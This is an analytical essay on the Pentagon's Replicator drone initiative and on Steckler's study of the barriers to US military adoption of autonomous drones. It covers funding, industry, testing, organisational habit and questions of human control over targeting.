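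Hundreds of drones had arrived by the summer of 2025, according to T.S. Allen, an Army officer who had directed the first phase. He said at a Brookings event, transcribed as *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), that thousands more were on contract when he left, a couple of months before the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also reports hundreds, but it cites a former official and links to the same event. The Pentagon would not give a number, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). Allen had no reason to understate his own results, so the shortfall is probably real, though more drones may have arrived after he left.

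Most of those delivered were Switchblade 600s, according to Steckler. The Switchblade is a small drone that carries a warhead and circles while an operator watches its video and picks a target. Two other Replicator drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100, are for reconnaissance. The Pentagon bought much of the autonomy separately. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) announced a second round of purchases that included software to make other Replicator systems more autonomous.

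The word "autonomous" in Replicator's goal therefore covered flying, navigating and working in groups, as well as any choice of target. Hicks could have met her goal without fielding any autonomous weapons in the sense used here. Some of the systems are still secret, so a few may do more than the public list suggests.

### Whose money, and whose drones

Replicator began without a budget of its own. The Pentagon asked Congress to let it move $300 million from other programmes, obtained another $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard study based on 29 interviews, explains why moving money was slow. A transfer above $15 million, or above 20 per cent of a budget line if that is less, needed the agreement of senior members of four congressional committees. Those committees then kept asking for detailed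 updates.

The Army, Navy and Air Force resisted Replicator most strongly when they discovered they would be paying for much of it at the expense of their own programmes. Haley and two colleagues concluded that the resistance was mainly about budgets, because drones in these numbers did not threaten the services' central roles. One of the three had worked at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that ran Replicator, and may have been more inclined to see the services as the obstacle.

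The source of the money seems to have mattered more than the amount. At roughly $100,000 each, the first $500 million would have covered about 5,000 Switchblades, but the Pentagon also bought boats, other drones and software. Even so, Aditi Kumar, the unit's former principal deputy director, said at Brookings that her team had not thought it needed a larger defence budget.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that the services' control of the money also led them to insist on existing types of contract instead of faster ones. It meant that a committee of the military branches selected the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. After the committee picked the Switchblade, one office managed the aircraft and another managed its munition.

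Kumar defended letting the services lead, arguing that the Pentagon could not have sustained or repeated the effort if her unit had bought everything itself. She was defending her own programme, and Steckler's officials are anonymous, but the two accounts are compatible. A service that chooses its own drones may take longer to buy them but be more likely to train crews and order spare batteries afterwards.

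### Factories and faulty boats

Kumar recalled that the manufacturer was still producing Switchblades "in the single digits", although she did not say over what period. If she meant nine a month, it would have made 216 in two years. Replicator therefore depended on companies expanding production quickly, although the United States relies on China for drone batteries and other parts. American workers who make drones and electronics also earn about ten times as much as comparable workers in Ukraine.

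Some of the equipment also failed. The Ukrainian news site Mezha, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes tests in California in which drones failed to launch, steering gear on uncrewed boats broke down and software for identifying objects made errors. Defense One (2026) reports that Replicator's drones were hard to connect to existing command systems.

The software errors are the clearest public sign that identification problems contributed to Replicator's troubles. It is unclear from the summary whether the software was meant to detect targets or obstacles, such as other boats. A broken rudder would have delayed a boat whether its targets were selected by a person or automatically.

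By November 2025 the Pentagon had moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems, conceding in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". The manager took over all uncrewed ground vehicles and small aircraft, and almost all uncrewed sea vehicles (Breaking Defense, 2026). In August the Department of the Navy (2026) created a similar post and blamed slow deliveries on years of fragmented requirements, funding and purchasing. That explanation fits what people inside Replicator described, although officials announcing a new office have a reason to blame the old ones.

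The Pentagon has also bought drones quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. In the first phase of a separate competition for more than $1 billion in contracts, a fibre-optic drone from Ukraine's Skyfall scored 99.3 out of 100, over ten points ahead of the runner-up. A pilot steers that drone all the way to its target, so even when buying quickly, the Pentagon gave its top score to a weapon that leaves the decision with a person.

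### Eight kinds of barrier

Replicator is one of several cases in Steckler's study, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in August 2026. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, examined what slows the American military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his main example. He drew on his Army experience and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. He sorted the obstacles into eight overlapping groups and judged which would give way in a total war against an equal opponent such as China.

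| Barrier | Example | What a major war would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough computing power | Bring money and talent, but perhaps not solve the hardest problems |
| Culture | Pilots treat drones as helpers for helicopters | Overcome resistance after a slow start |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices manage one weapon | Remove much of it quickly |
| Politics | Congress keeps an old drone that the Air Force wants to retire | Remove most of it first |
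| Industry | Factories depend on Chinese parts | Raise output, but leave shortages of parts and high labour costs |
| Testing | A new aircraft needs years of trials | Shorten trials, but keep a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | Units receive drones without doctrine or training | Leave much of the difficulty in place |
| Oversight | A commander must clear an attack | Speed up clearance, but leave commanders in charge |

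This method is good for finding obstacles but cannot show how much each one matters. Steckler does not estimate how many months each barrier adds, and his interviewees knew most about the barriers they had faced themselves. Early obstacles can also hide later ones. If a factory never delivers a drone, no officer has to decide whether to trust it, and the public record will show only an industrial problem.

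His forecast for a major war is a judgement based on mixed historical evidence. The United States set up a board to direct its war industry within weeks of Pearl Harbor. But it rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. Even proven equipment takes time to bring into use. Washington agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have F-16 fighters, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukrainian pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently.

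### The Apache and the Shadow

Steckler's best evidence about habit comes from his own branch of the Army. In Iraq in 2006, Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apache attack helicopters. Its brigade commander told him that missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked together. If those figures are right, the pairing cut the failure rate by up to three quarters. The task force kept experimenting, constantly upgraded its equipment and assigned each aircraft according to what the mission needed.

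In 2014 the Army began experimenting with pairing Apache helicopters with the RQ-7 Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone, but it saw this only as a stopgap replacement for the scout helicopters it was retiring. It chose the Shadow because the drone was familiar and could connect to the Apache. The drone was supposed to find and mark targets while the helicopter fired from behind cover.

The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Its controls were not well integrated into the Apache's cockpit, so busy crews had to turn their attention from their own sensors to deal with faults. Some units deployed without their Shadows. A former operator said infantry units had valued the drone for reconnaissance, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

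The Army nonetheless continued the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the pairing. Officers gained more by reporting success than by admitting the drone was unsuitable, and junior leaders had few ways to complain. Some senior officers also wanted to protect crewed aircraft. In 2016 the general running the Army's aviation centre warned that if the drone force grew too big, "you start taking away from manned platforms".

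A helicopter crew always decided whether to fire, so the Army was not protecting human control over attacks. Steckler does not report that the drone misidentified targets. The Army chose an unsuitable drone, the Shadow, out of habit, and kept it for so long for the same reason. Crews rightly stopped using it because of its technical limits.

Allen also described a related habit of thinking, in which almost everyone in the American forces sees the main job as gaining superiority over an area of land, sea or air. Cheap drones are good at denying an enemy the use of an area, as Ukraine has shown. An officer who expects to control the sky has less use for a drone that only makes it dangerous for both sides.

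### Why testing takes so long

Development of the Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter for reconnaissance and targeting support, began quickly. After an urgent request in 2011, the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $262 million contract in 2012, and the aircraft first flew in 2013. But it was not ready for operations until 2019, after further development and operational and safety assessments. Accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft.

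Steckler uses the case to show how long testing can take, but he does not separate time spent on trials from time spent fixing the aircraft. Given the accidents, the testers seem to have had good reason to be careful. The aircraft they were assessing helped people find targets, so the delay had little to do with letting a machine choose what to attack.

Too little testing can also hold back a weapon. The Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine because it had not been tested enough against jamming. Haley and colleagues found that American test ranges were built largely for crewed aircraft. Drones on these ranges share the sky with civil traffic, and rules against interfering with other people's signals make it hard to practise under heavy jamming. A programme can therefore wait months for a suitable range, or skip the test and discover faults in battle.

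In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its central weapons-testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. Two former directors of the office warned that troops might get "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The cuts may matter little for cheap piloted drones, because soldiers can try them and throw them away. But under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must see evidence that an autonomous weapon works reliably before the forces get it. With fewer testers, they may have to delay approval or rely on weaker evidence.

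### Money and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, who later worked on Directive 3000.09, offered a general explanation for such delays in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. His "adoption-capacity theory" holds that how fast armed forces adopt an invention depends on its cost and how much they must reorganise to use it well. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require extensive reorganisation, which helps explain why few navies operate them.

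Small drones are individually cheap, but an army has to reorganise a lot to use them. It has to train pilots, form units, reserve radio frequencies, keep drones out of the way of helicopters and artillery shells, and transport thousands of batteries. It also has to reward the people who do this work. American drone operators are enlisted soldiers who earn less than helicopter pilots and still do the menial jobs that go with their rank. Steckler writes that Replicator brought no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to fight with them.

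The theory fits the contrast with Ukraine. The United States has far more money, but its military is also organised far more around expensive crewed aircraft. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted cheap pilot-flown drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. The leaders gave way when front-line units needed the drones to avoid losing ground.

However, Horowitz's theory does not explain why an organisation refuses to change. Officers might refuse to reorganise around autonomous weapons to protect pilots' jobs, or because they expect the weapons to hit their own troops. The theory would predict slow adoption in both cases, so it cannot replace the explanations based on identification and control, which may be among the reasons that reorganising is hard.

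### Identification and control under other names

Several of Steckler's eight barriers include the problems that Patriot crews and missile designers faced. Among the technical problems, he lists target identification tasks such as telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one, a soldier from a civilian and a friend from an enemy. Batteries and navigation are also technical problems, but they would limit a drone even if a person chose every target.

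Testing also only partly concerns target identification. Engine trials have nothing to do with it, while trials of an autonomous weapon largely measure what it will hit. Steckler includes trust under integration, and his example is the captain who delayed an AI update off Yemen. Trust depends partly on training and partly on whether the system has been right before.

Oversight is the clearest example of a concern about control. Commanders limit who may attack, and when, because they answer for the result. Crews can fire in self-defence without the usual clearance, and Steckler asks whether an autonomous system can ever act in self-defence. Better sensors would not settle this, because someone has to decide what a machine may do to protect itself when no person is at risk.

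Politics, bureaucracy and industry have much less to do with identification or control, although some political opposition, such as the campaign against "killer robots", is about both. Steckler expects a major war to remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, but expects industrial shortages to last, along with commanders' authority over force and their refusal to field weapons that put their own troops at unacceptable risk. If he is right, identification and control would make up a larger share of the obstacles that remained in a major war.

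Replicator shows that money, industry and habit can delay a weapon even when a person controls it. The same procurement system has produced large numbers of homing missiles, which people aim, but the United States is not publicly known to have deployed any offensive weapon that chooses its own targets. Money, industry and habit are poor explanations for this difference because they slow both kinds of weapon equally.

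Procurement could still account for part of it if autonomy makes a weapon more expensive or slower to buy. But some of that extra cost comes from the identification problem. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 test attacks. If each used up a $100,000 drone, the trials would cost $300 million, as much as the Pentagon first moved to Replicator from other programmes. Testers could save most of that by removing the warheads and reusing the drones, but they would still need ranges with realistic decoys, civilian vehicles and friendly troops. The Pentagon would record all of this as testing costs and late delivery.

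Kumar, who had spent much of her time on Replicator dealing with money, contracts and factories, expected the human questions to take longest. When the moderator at the Brookings event asked her which of several imagined robotic defences might exist in five to ten years, she said she thought the technology was feasible and the main constraints were organisational and human. These included prototyping and testing, working through the directive on autonomy, and deciding where human judgement was appropriate. She said working all that out was "probably the longest pole in the tent".
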